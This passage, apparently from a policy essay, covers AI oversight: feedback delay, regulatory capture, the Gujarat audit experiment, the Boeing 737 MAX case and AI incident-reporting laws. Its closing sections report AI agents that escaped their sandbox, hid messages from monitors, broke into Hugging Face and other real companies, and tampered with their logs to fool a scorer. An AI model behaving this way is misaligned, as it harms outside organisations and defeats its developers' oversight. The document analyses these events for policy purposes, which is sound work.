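In practice, small errors in the model grow along with the harm. Suppose a regulator believes that a harm doubles every four months when it really doubles every 3.6. The regulator will expect the harm to grow eightfold in a year, but it will grow tenfold. Old information can also mislead people about the direction of change. Chin and colleagues describe a political party that stops campaigning in a district because its months-old poll shows it ahead, although a scandal has since wiped out its lead.

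Uncertainty about the length of the delay is a further problem. The control theory paper looks for a single controller that can keep an unstable system stable for every delay between zero and some maximum. That maximum can be finite no matter how well the controller is designed. A regulator often faces the same uncertainty, since it can't know whether a company will comply next week or appeal for two years.

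Even a perfect prediction doesn't undo the harm done before the response takes effect. A harm that doubles every 3.6 months becomes about ten times as large in a year. Society can probably live with the result if the harm started with ten small thefts. But if there were ten thousand at the start, the regulator may regain control in the mathematical sense long after this has stopped mattering to the public.

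### When those regulated adapt

The fraud in the equation grows mechanically, but companies and criminals pay attention to what regulators do. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, studies what happens when people adjust to an authority that responds late. In his model, simple decision-makers called agents can either conform or behave radically. Radical behaviour pays better but may bring punishment. The share of radical agents, x, changes according to this equation:

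x′(t) = x(t) (1 − x(t)) [a − C p(x(t − Δ))]

Here a is the advantage of radical behaviour, not a growth rate as before. C is the size of the punishment, p is the probability of receiving it, and Δ is the authority's delay. The share of radical agents rises when the expected punishment is smaller than the advantage and falls when it is larger. The factor x(1 − x) slows the change when nearly all agents behave the same way.

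The probability of punishment rises as radical behaviour spreads, following an S-shaped curve around a threshold. The authority's sharpness, k, determines how steep the curve is, and this k again differs from the one in the fraud equation. An authority with a low k increases punishment gradually, while one with a high k tolerates almost everything below the threshold and punishes almost everything above it.

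Without a delay, the population settles where the expected punishment equals the advantage. Itkin proves that, with a delay, this balance is stable only if the strength of the response times the delay is less than π/2 (about 1.57). The strength is C x(1 − x) p′(x) at the point of balance, where p′(x) is the steepness of the curve. A steeper response requires a shorter delay for the balance to be stable.

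For example, suppose the advantage is 0.5, the penalty is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. The population balances when half the agents are radical and an agent has an even chance of punishment. The steepness at that point is k/4, where k is the sharpness, so the strength of the response is 1 × 0.25 × k/4, or k/16. With a sharpness of 10, the strength is 0.625 and the longest stable delay is about 2.5 units of time. Halving the sharpness to 5 doubles the longest stable delay to about 5.0 units.

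With a longer delay than that, the population cycles between radicalism and conformity. More agents become radical while the authority is still looking at an old, reassuring figure. The crackdown therefore arrives late and continues after they have started to conform, and when it ends they become radical again. These cycles don't depend on exponential growth. The same limit of π/2 applies to the fraud equation when a is zero, so an authority that responds too strongly to outdated information can destabilise even a harm that wouldn't have grown by itself.

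Itkin then tested the idea in a simulation of 240 agents in six loosely connected communities, running each set-up 50 times. Some agents followed a fixed pattern and ignored punishment. Reactive agents had no memory and took more risks whenever the authority's alarm was low. Learning agents kept a running estimate of how well each kind of behaviour had turned out for them, including past punishments. The table gives the percentage of runs that Itkin classed as "runaway".

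| Delay in steps | Fixed agents | Reactive agents | Learning agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

A run counted as "runaway" if the share of radical agents rose above 40 per cent at some point in its second half. The average share over that period never exceeded 30 per cent, so radical behaviour swung widely within bounds instead of taking over. The percentage of runs classed as runaway also depends on the threshold Itkin chose. For reactive agents at a delay of 20 steps, a threshold of 30 per cent would have classed every run as runaway, while a threshold of 50 per cent would have included only 64 per cent of them.

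The comparison between agents is more informative than the exact figures. A company that cuts safety work whenever enforcement seems inactive resembles a reactive agent, and it makes a slow regulator's job much harder. A company that remembers its last fine is easier to regulate, though delay can still cause problems. The fixed agents in the table were stable because they ignored punishment, which is little reassurance, since the authority couldn't have corrected them.

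Sharper responses also led to more runaway runs in the simulation. With learning agents and a delay of 15 steps, 16 per cent of runs were runaway at a sharpness of 3, 52 per cent at 10 and 64 per cent at 40. Itkin therefore recommends gradual responses, while accepting that they take effect more slowly.

Itkin's model is best read as proof that delay alone can cause instability, without any outside shock or bad intentions, and not as a forecast for AI companies. He calls his equation a caricature, and the simulated agents couldn't talk to each other or plan a strategy. He also chose settings in which the theory predicted instability, and he cites earlier work by Iijima on a class of models that stayed stable whatever the delay. Whether delay causes instability in a given industry depends on how companies respond.

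Real companies can also adapt in ways that the agents couldn't. Paz expects them to split a regulated system into parts, move it to another jurisdiction or design it around the legal categories. The harm would then reappear somewhere the regulator isn't looking. Paz has no measurements to support this argument, but it points to a delay that Itkin's model leaves out: the time a regulator needs to notice that the problem has moved.

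### Harm that nobody can undo

In both equations the harm can fall again, but irreversible harms only accumulate. The relevant measure for them is therefore the total that builds up during the delay.

An AI system might at first cause one irreversible injury a month, with the rate doubling every 3.6 months. If correcting it takes a year, it will injure about 47 people in that time, compared with 12 if the rate had stayed the same. Correcting it 3.6 months sooner would prevent more than half of those injuries, which is a strong argument for faster feedback as well as for earlier action.

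The argument for earlier action is strongest when the first serious event would be intolerable. Ashby's thirsty animal survives because there are many stages between comfort and death. If a harm has no mild form that people can observe, they get no feedback until it is too late.

Technologies can also become hard to change even when each harm they cause is reversible. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody can tell then what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on it that change is slow and expensive. American cities, for instance, grew up around the car, and few could now do without it.

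This makes delay more damaging than the fraud equation implies. In that equation, a regulator can correct as strongly after two years as after two months. On Collingridge's account, its corrections weaken as the technology spreads, because more customers object and more businesses would have to rebuild their systems. If the strength of the correction falls below the growth rate of the harm, the regulator fails even with perfect and immediate information. Paz similarly writes that the timing of regulation matters as much as its content.

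The dilemma applies only partly to software. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every customer overnight. But the developer can't recall copies that people have downloaded, or easily change the habits and business processes that have formed around the model. Rules can become entrenched too, which is the other half of the evidence dilemma that Ziosi and colleagues describe.

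### Acting before the evidence is complete

People who accept the argument from delay usually want limits that apply before anyone has shown that a particular system is harmful. These may be conditions for release, or a ban on giving an AI agent certain powers until its developer shows that someone can stop it. Such limits are feedforward controls, and they suit irreversible harms best, because authorities can lift a mistaken restriction but can't reverse a death. They can go out of date, as the EU's threshold for training computation can, so feedback is still necessary.

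Automatic triggers can shorten the delay in making a decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare them to a stock exchange's rule that halts trading when prices move beyond a set level. The exchange wrote the rule before any panic, so nobody has to persuade others to halt trading during one. An equivalent for AI might suspend an agent's access to payments when confirmed thefts pass a set number.

Itkin's results suggest caution in designing an automatic trigger. Such a trigger is about as sharp as a response can be, and sharp responses tolerate the least delay, so the data must arrive at least as quickly as the trigger acts. A stock exchange can use one because it gets prices immediately. A trigger that relied on six-month-old incident reports could stop a product after its developer had repaired it, then allow it back just as a new fault was spreading.

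Slower deployment would give regulators more time to act, without requiring courts or legislatures to speed up. In the fraud equation, if a harm takes twice as long to double, regulators can also take twice as long to act, 10.4 months instead of 5.2 in the faster example. A developer could achieve something like this by releasing a model to a limited number of users and waiting for reports before admitting more.

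Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI laboratories publish two figures, how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check it. If building regularly takes less time than checking, unchecked systems will accumulate however diligent the checkers are. The proposal doesn't require anyone to slow down, but they note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to improve its most advanced models more slowly. They explain that this is difficult because each company can slow only its own work, and a company that stops alone may lose its position without making anyone safer.

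Another answer is to put fast feedback loops inside slow ones. A bank can block a suspicious payment in seconds, even if changing fraud law takes years. Powell cites John Platt's argument that the framers of the US Constitution designed its checks to work at different speeds for different purposes. Telukunta and colleagues borrow two related ideas from the cybernetician Stafford Beer: each part of an organisation should be able to regulate itself, and a severe alarm should go directly to someone with the authority to act.

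Probably the best reply to the claim that public institutions are too slow is that a regulator doesn't have to respond to each incident if it can set the rules for a faster local feedback loop and check that the loop works. Gros's model is consistent with this, since it stayed stable under much greater strain when some responses were quick.

But local loops can miss problems that cross their boundaries. Telukunta and colleagues classified documented failures of AI agents in business use and found that 82 per cent involved more than one level, as when one agent's mistake spread to other agents and then overwhelmed the human supervisors. None of the 22 software tools they examined fully covered the interactions between agents. They also scored 35 public deployments by businesses on a maturity scale they had devised, and all 35 fell into the lowest band. Fast local loops are a reasonable plan,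 but this evidence suggests that few companies have built them well.

The company that runs the system also tends to own the fastest feedback loops. It sees the logs first, decides what counts as an alarm and pays the people who respond. An outside regulator that relies on those loops to make up for its own delay has to trust the company to report what it finds.

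## The view that those being checked come to control the checks

People who hold this view think that the organisations under scrutiny have a motive to weaken audits, incident reports and regulatory review, and usually the means as well. For example, an auditor who wants the company's business again next year has a reason to report favourably, and even an audit finished within a day is of little use if its findings are wrong.

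A company can choose and pay its own auditor, so an auditor who writes a harsh report risks losing a client. It can set the scope of the check and leave out the part most likely to fail. It can employ most of the people who understand the technology, so the regulator has to rely on their account of it. It can also learn to satisfy whatever inspectors measure while the harm continues. All of this can happen without bribery, and honest people can go along with it for years.

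### The economics of capture

Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator or auditor serves the interests of those it should check. The economic theory of capture starts with George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Stigler pointed out that an industry may want regulation, because the state can keep out competitors, fix prices and hand out subsidies. Suppose that each year a rule costs a million customers $1 each and brings ten companies $100,000 each. The customers have little reason to find out about the rule, while the companies will pay for lobbyists. Stigler concluded that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

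One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes and fares and had not let in any new major airline since 1938. He also compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were looser in states with many farm trucks and in states where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. States with better roads also had looser limits, so these interests were only part of the explanation.

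Later economists made the theory less absolute. Sam Peltzman argued in 1976 that politicians usually split the gains between an industry and consumers, because giving the industry everything would lose them too many consumers' votes. In Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's 1991 model, a regulator learns something about a firm that the legislature doesn't know, and the firm can reward the regulator for keeping quiet. The legislature can respond by rewarding disclosure or by reducing what the firm gains from secrecy.

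*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, argues that people diagnose capture too readily. A decision that pleases an industry doesn't prove capture. An accuser should also show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it, and that the industry worked to cause that shift. By that test, an underfunded regulator that misses a danger hasn't necessarily been captured, because lack of money may explain the failure.

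### Audits that produce comfort

An audit can also fail without anyone gaining control of the auditor. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power describes how auditing grew rapidly in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, as auditors moved beyond company accounts into medicine, teaching, technology and the environment. He attributes this growth to political demands for accountability.

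Power argues that auditors tend to examine an organisation's own system of controls instead of the work itself, because the controls are easier to check. For example, it is much easier to establish whether a hospital has a complaints procedure and keeps minutes of its meetings than whether it treats its patients well. The audit becomes a ritual that reassures ministers, investors and the public that somebody is checking. Auditors still carry out the comparison step of the feedback loop, but they compare one set of documents with another.

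Power expects organisations to respond to audits in one of two ways. Some set up a compliance office to deal with the auditors while everyone else carries on as before. Others reorganise their real work around what auditors can count, so that a teacher may spend more time recording lessons and less time preparing them.

The weakness of the thesis is that a clean audit looks much the same whether the organisation is excellent or the audit is an empty ritual. Critics have also questioned the mechanism that sustains the audit society. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) points to his later model, which centres on the audit trail and treats it as a process that shapes organisations. But to tell a ritual from a real check, somebody has to measure the same thing again independently, as four economists arranged in the Indian state of Gujarat.

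### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. As safeguards, the board recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for false reports, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row.

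In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that nobody trusted the audit results. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors evidently saved money by skipping some measurements. The pollution board thought the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry then went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board didn't follow them up, but lost.

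The economists worked with the board to test a different arrangement at 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They chose about half the factories at random for the new system, while the rest continued to hire their own auditors. The economists randomly assigned an auditor to each chosen factory and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough for the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the economists also tied pay to accuracy, giving the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

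Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also checked factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported only 7 per cent of these factories as over the legal limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution. The colleges found 59 per cent over it. Auditors had placed 73 per cent of their readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but only 19 per cent of the colleges' readings fell in that range. The auditors had apparently invented figures that would pass without attracting attention.

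Across all pollutants, 56 per cent of back-check readings at these factories met the legal limits, but auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher. The new system cut this exaggeration by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 points. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still placed 39 per cent of particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

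Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, which makes the result much more convincing. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new terms than under the old ones, so the reform didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution at the factories in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories influenced the average. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they thought the extreme readings were genuine.

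The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution. They had the most to fear from the board, which threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was up to 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits led factories to cut pollution mainly where they expected a penalty.

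Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes as one package, so they can't tell how much each contributed. The accuracy bonus probably helped, because reported pollution jumped when it began, but the researchers didn't randomize it separately. They argue that the changes reinforce one another. Higher pay without back-checks, for example, might have given auditors more money for the same false report. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the people doing the back-checks could eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

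### Who pays, and who comes back

Evidence from clothing and other consumer goods supports the same conclusion, though it comes from comparisons rather than an experiment. Large brands hire private auditors to check their suppliers' factories for child labour, unsafe buildings and other breaches of a code of conduct. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan weeks after auditors had certified its working conditions. Locked exits and barred windows trapped some of the workers.

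*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when a member of the audit team had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

Short and colleagues suggest that a returning auditor may recheck the problems from last time and miss new ones, or may come to see matters as the managers do. However, suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from the others in ways the data don't capture, and a low count of violations can mean a better factory. The study is therefore weaker evidence than the Gujarat study about the effect of payment alone, but it covers many more countries and auditors.

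*Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) draws on this research to recommend that audited organisations not pay their own auditors and that auditors rotate. But rotation has limits. In Gujarat, the rules already made factories change audit firms after three years, but each new firm still had a reason to please the factory.

Making auditors independent isn't enough to improve a factory either. In a related study, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that working conditions improved more when the monitoring programme took a cooperative approach and when auditors were highly trained, especially when both were true. Suppliers also improved more when they faced a greater risk of public exposure. A factory may need auditors who will report a locked fire exit and can also explain how to fix it.

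### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation is the best-known success of incident reporting, but it has also drawn one of the most serious accusations of capture. In October 2018 and March 2019, two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing all 346 people on board. Both had MCAS, flight control software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor, which gave false readings in both crashes.

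The FAA had certified the 737 MAX in 2017, but Boeing's own employees did much of the checking. American law lets the FAA delegate certification to qualified people in the industry, who act on its behalf while the manufacturer pays their salaries. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. The FAA had at first kept the review of MCAS safety documents for itself, but later delegated that to Boeing too.

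The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, called the outcome regulatory capture. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the employees who acted for the FAA said they had experienced "undue pressure". Several of them raised important problems inside Boeing but didn't pass them on to the FAA. Individual engineers had previously dealt directly with a contact at the FAA, but a programme that began in 2005 put Boeing managers between them, partly to reduce the number of enquiries to the FAA's experts.

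Boeing also influenced how closely others examined MCAS. According to the committee's findings, as Good Morning America reported them, Boeing failed to classify MCAS as critical to safety and played down its novelty to avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training. An engineer can review every document and still miss the danger if the documents describe a minor change to an old system.

A separate review by aviation authorities from several countries, which the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites, found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, while about 1,500 Boeing employees carried out delegated work. The reviewers thought that FAA specialists would probably have seen that MCAS could overpower other flight controls if they had known its details.

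Such numbers could result from understaffing as easily as from capture. The committee found that senior FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own experts on the 737 MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection, which is stronger evidence of capture.

The head of the FAA, Stephen Dickson, told Congress that the certification system wasn't broken but could improve. His view had some support. Regulators around the world delegate certification because manufacturers know their aircraft best, and the FAA had done so for more than 50 years. American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. But that figure excludes both 737 MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines. A good overall record may also have encouraged the FAA to delegate more.

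### What critics say about AI audits

Critics of AI auditing see similar incentives, with fewer of the standards that older industries have developed. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini surveyed 152 people involved in algorithmic audits and interviewed ten leaders in the field. They found that "audit" had no settled meaning, so it was hard to verify a company's claim to have been audited. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which draws on this and related work, notes that evaluators may have a conflict of interest when AI developers pay them or buy other services from them.

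Costanza-Chock and colleagues want compulsory independent audits against defined standards, publication of the main findings, and some form of accreditation for auditors. They would involve the people most likely to be harmed, who may ask questions a company would leave out. They also want a standard way to report harm, and they want operators to tell people when an algorithm makes decisions about them.

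In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji and colleagues argue for auditors who don't work for the company at all, such as academics, journalists and campaign groups. Outsiders are freer to choose what to examine, but they lack access to the system and may face legal threats. Raji and colleagues therefore call for access and legal protection, and for a body to oversee auditors. They warn that auditing won't make companies accountable unless somebody also designs the institutions around it.

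The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of the technology industry, argues in *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* (2023) that audits can strengthen the largest companies, which have the money to carry them out and the influence to define them. Auditors may establish that face recognition works equally well on everyone without asking whether an employer should be using it. AI Now prefers clear prohibitions, stronger competition law and rules that make companies prove their products are safe. These would leave less for auditors to decide, although regulators would still have to check whether companies obeyed the prohibitions.

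Regulators also depend on the industry for expertise. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), whose research Microsoft funded, says that developers often don't share what they know about a model's weaknesses, probably to protect commercial confidentiality. A bank that uses the model may not know about them, so a financial regulator that questions the bank won't learn about them either. This is a problem even if everyone is honest, and it gives the developer considerable influence over what the regulator worries about.

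AI developers can also tailor their models to the tests used to evaluate them. Many evaluators rely on benchmarks, standard sets of tasks on which they score different models. Dave and colleagues simulated a market in which six developers learned from their scores which abilities the benchmarks rewarded, and invested accordingly. Scores drifted away from what users needed, although no developer was told to cheat. Keeping a benchmark's contents private narrowed the gap for most benchmarks but widened it for a few. This suggests that secrecy won't fix a test that measures the wrong abilities. However, the researchers built part of the result into the simulation by making the benchmarks reward different abilities from those users wanted, and they offer the result as a hypothesis to test.

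### Changing the incentives

Gujarat is the best evidence that audits can become worthless, but also that they can be repaired, which supports the view that feedback can work if it is well designed. The researchers changed who chose the auditor, who paid and who checked the work, and most of the false reporting disappeared, even though the factories, the pollution limits and many of the auditors stayed the same. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per factory and the costs at $1,300.

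An AI version could require developers to pay into a public fund. A regulator would then assign each auditor and set the fee, and a second team would repeat some of the tests. Some partial measures have already been proposed. Dave and colleagues cite minimum conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum that cover access to models, pay that depends on the outcome, and when an evaluator should step aside.

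The back-checks would be harder to copy for AI. Two teams can measure the same chimney ten days apart, with the same instruments and against the same legal limit. An AI developer may have changed the model by then, and two competent auditors may disagree about what counts as a dangerous answer. The developer would have to preserve the version the first team tested, and the regulator would have to specify in advance what both teams should look for. Random assignment also needs a supply of qualified auditors. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, and each could get to know a textile plant fairly quickly. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs more time to understand the client, but these would bring back some of the familiarity that worries Short and colleagues.

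The other difficulty is political. The economists in Gujarat had a court order already requiring audits, a regulator willing to cooperate, and outside money. When they published their results, they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. One explanation, from Stigler's theory, is that companies that benefit from friendly auditors will fight harder to keep them than the public will to replace them. But the companies don't always win. In 1978 Congress opened air routes and fares to competition over the objections of most large airlines, and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which Stigler had used as an example, closed a few years later.

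## Do the events that matter get reported?

A regulator can correct only the problems it knows about, and the company that runs an AI system usually learns of them first. The law requires the company to report only events that meet a reporting threshold. If lawmakers set the threshold too high, officials hear about a danger only after it has hurt people, but if they set it too low, officials may receive more reports than they can read.

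So far, lawmakers have mostly set the threshold for reporting high. In a serious incident in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers, and California officials concluded that the state's new law didn't require OpenAI to report it.

### What the laws require

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report a "serious incident" within set deadlines once the Act's duties apply to them. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident". The table uses the definitions and deadlines from *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*.

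| Law | Event | Must harm have happened? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days |
| EU AI Act | A death | Yes | 10 days |
| EU AI Act | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Yes | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, which leads to death or injury | Yes | 15 days |
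| SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk | Yes | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Loss of control of a model, which causes death or injury | Yes | 15 days |
| SB 53 | A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and so shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | No | 15 days |

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as California does (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). When New York's law takes effect in January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report such an incident (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). An earlier version of the law set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. All three states combine incident reporting with rules on transparency and safety frameworks, which AEI's *Regulating the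 Frontier* (2026) compares.

Every event on the European list, and three of the four on the American one, must already have caused harm to be reportable. If a thief copies the weights of a frontier model and can run it without safeguards, SB 53 doesn't require the developer to report the theft until it leads to an injury or a death. By then, the thief may have passed the weights to thousands of other people.

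SB 53 also sets a shorter deadline for emergencies. A developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority once it learns that a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. This deadline doesn't broaden the definition of a critical safety incident, and a dangerous malfunction that hasn't yet hurt anyone can qualify only under the deception category.

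Both of California's deadlines run from the day the developer discovers the incident, which gives a company little reason to look hard for incidents. The report only has to contain the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description, and whether the incident arose from the company's internal use of a model. The law doesn't require other details that Arnold and Llerena say officials would want after a serious event, such as how the company found it, how long that took, whether staff had seen anything similar before, and how soon they warned the people affected.

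### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI models escaped from OpenAI's test systems and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026).

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note for other agents in a system that OpenAI used to store software packages. OpenAI had meant many of these agents to work separately and without internet access. The agents came to use the package store as a message board, and on 26 May an agent found a way onto the internet. In late May an internal team noticed both the message board and the unauthorised internet access.

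The tests continued, and on 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. In early July the agents used the package store so heavily that it stopped working. The security team opened an investigation, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the store, which also wiped the message board. OpenAI says the leaders of this response didn't know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication, although other staff had already come across it twice.

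By 8 July the agents had got back online and built a new message board. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Agents that got stuck began to look for help on outside services. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and a day later agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. They reached 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, Axios reports. About 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to an outside investigation described in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

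Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with the help of a language model that sorts real security signals from daily noise. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous AI system and said that the company had told law enforcement. The company didn't know which model was responsible. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to a model they could run on their own computers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

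On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had turned back to the company's internal network, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert that day led staff to investigate and begin stopping the tests. On 20 July staff linked the agents to the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI (2026) announced this publicly the next day.

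OpenAI staff had therefore seen the first signs about eight weeks before the company told anyone outside. If a law had required a report within 15 days of the late May sightings, officials would have had it by mid-June, nearly four weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. The report might still not have prevented the breach. OpenAI's own staff saw the evidence and carried on, so a short account of agents leaving each other notes might not have alarmed an official either. But OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

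### Why California didn't require a report

On 10 August two committees of the California Assembly held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told them that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

The breach clearly falls outside three of the law's four categories. It caused no known death or injury, which the law requires for both a loss of control and a theft of model weights. The damage was also far below the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe.

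The deception category is harder to dismiss. It requires that a model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, they thought it was arguable whether the agents had done this, because public accounts didn't show whether they had tried to hide their actions. Forlini reports that investigators later found agents had tampered with the logs of their own actions, which makes the case for deception much stronger. But the agents were mainly trying to fool the automated scorer that marked their exercises, and OpenAI could argue that deceiving a scorer isn't the same as subverting the company's monitoring.

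The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them, because ExploitGym was designed to test whether agents can hack a practice target, not whether they would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company.

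Finally, the behaviour must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, since the breach injured nobody, did limited financial damage and came nowhere near causing mass casualties. One could reply that the category should cover warnings like this one, in which hundreds of agents cooperated in a break-in that nobody ordered. But the developer is the first to judge whether the risk has materially increased, and it has an obvious interest in deciding that it hasn't.

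Arnold and Llerena also object that officials need a report to find out whether a model deceived its developer or has become more dangerous, yet the law's test requires one only when the developer already has reason to think so. They would make model theft and loss of control reportable even if nobody gets hurt, and would consider adding unexpected events, signs of dangerous abilities and security failures. They argue that lawmakers can include many kinds of event because each report takes so little work.

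The Office of Emergency Services replied that lawmakers didn't mean SB 53 to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That limit is reasonable for phishing emails and stolen passwords, which AI companies presumably deal with all the time, because the state would learn little about frontier models from reports on them. But in this case a company's own models attacked somebody else. A law could require a report whenever a developer's model gains unauthorised access to an outside system, and leave phishing to other laws.

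The law missed other events too. None of the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that summer triggered it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Mission Local adds that OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May, which the public learned only from a later Reuters report. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If the state receives no reports, it can't tell whether companies have nothing to report or are withholding reports.

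### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. On 23 July, staff began reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet, and by the next day they had found three incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Claude broke into real organisations' systems while trying to complete hacking exercises.

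In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude attacked the real one. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before a public registry removed it about an hour later. In the third, it scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

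The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so Anthropic had held the evidence for about three months without knowing it. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations before it published its account, and neither had noticed anything. A lower reporting threshold alone wouldn't have helped, because the duty to report starts with discovery and nobody had discovered the incidents. The law would also have had to require developers to search their logs.

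Even a deliberate search can miss incidents. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which took place in January 2026. It was in a set of transcripts that Anthropic's first search had overlooked and that staff found in August while gathering material for METR, the evaluation group. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from work unrelated to hacking, and found no other incident as severe.

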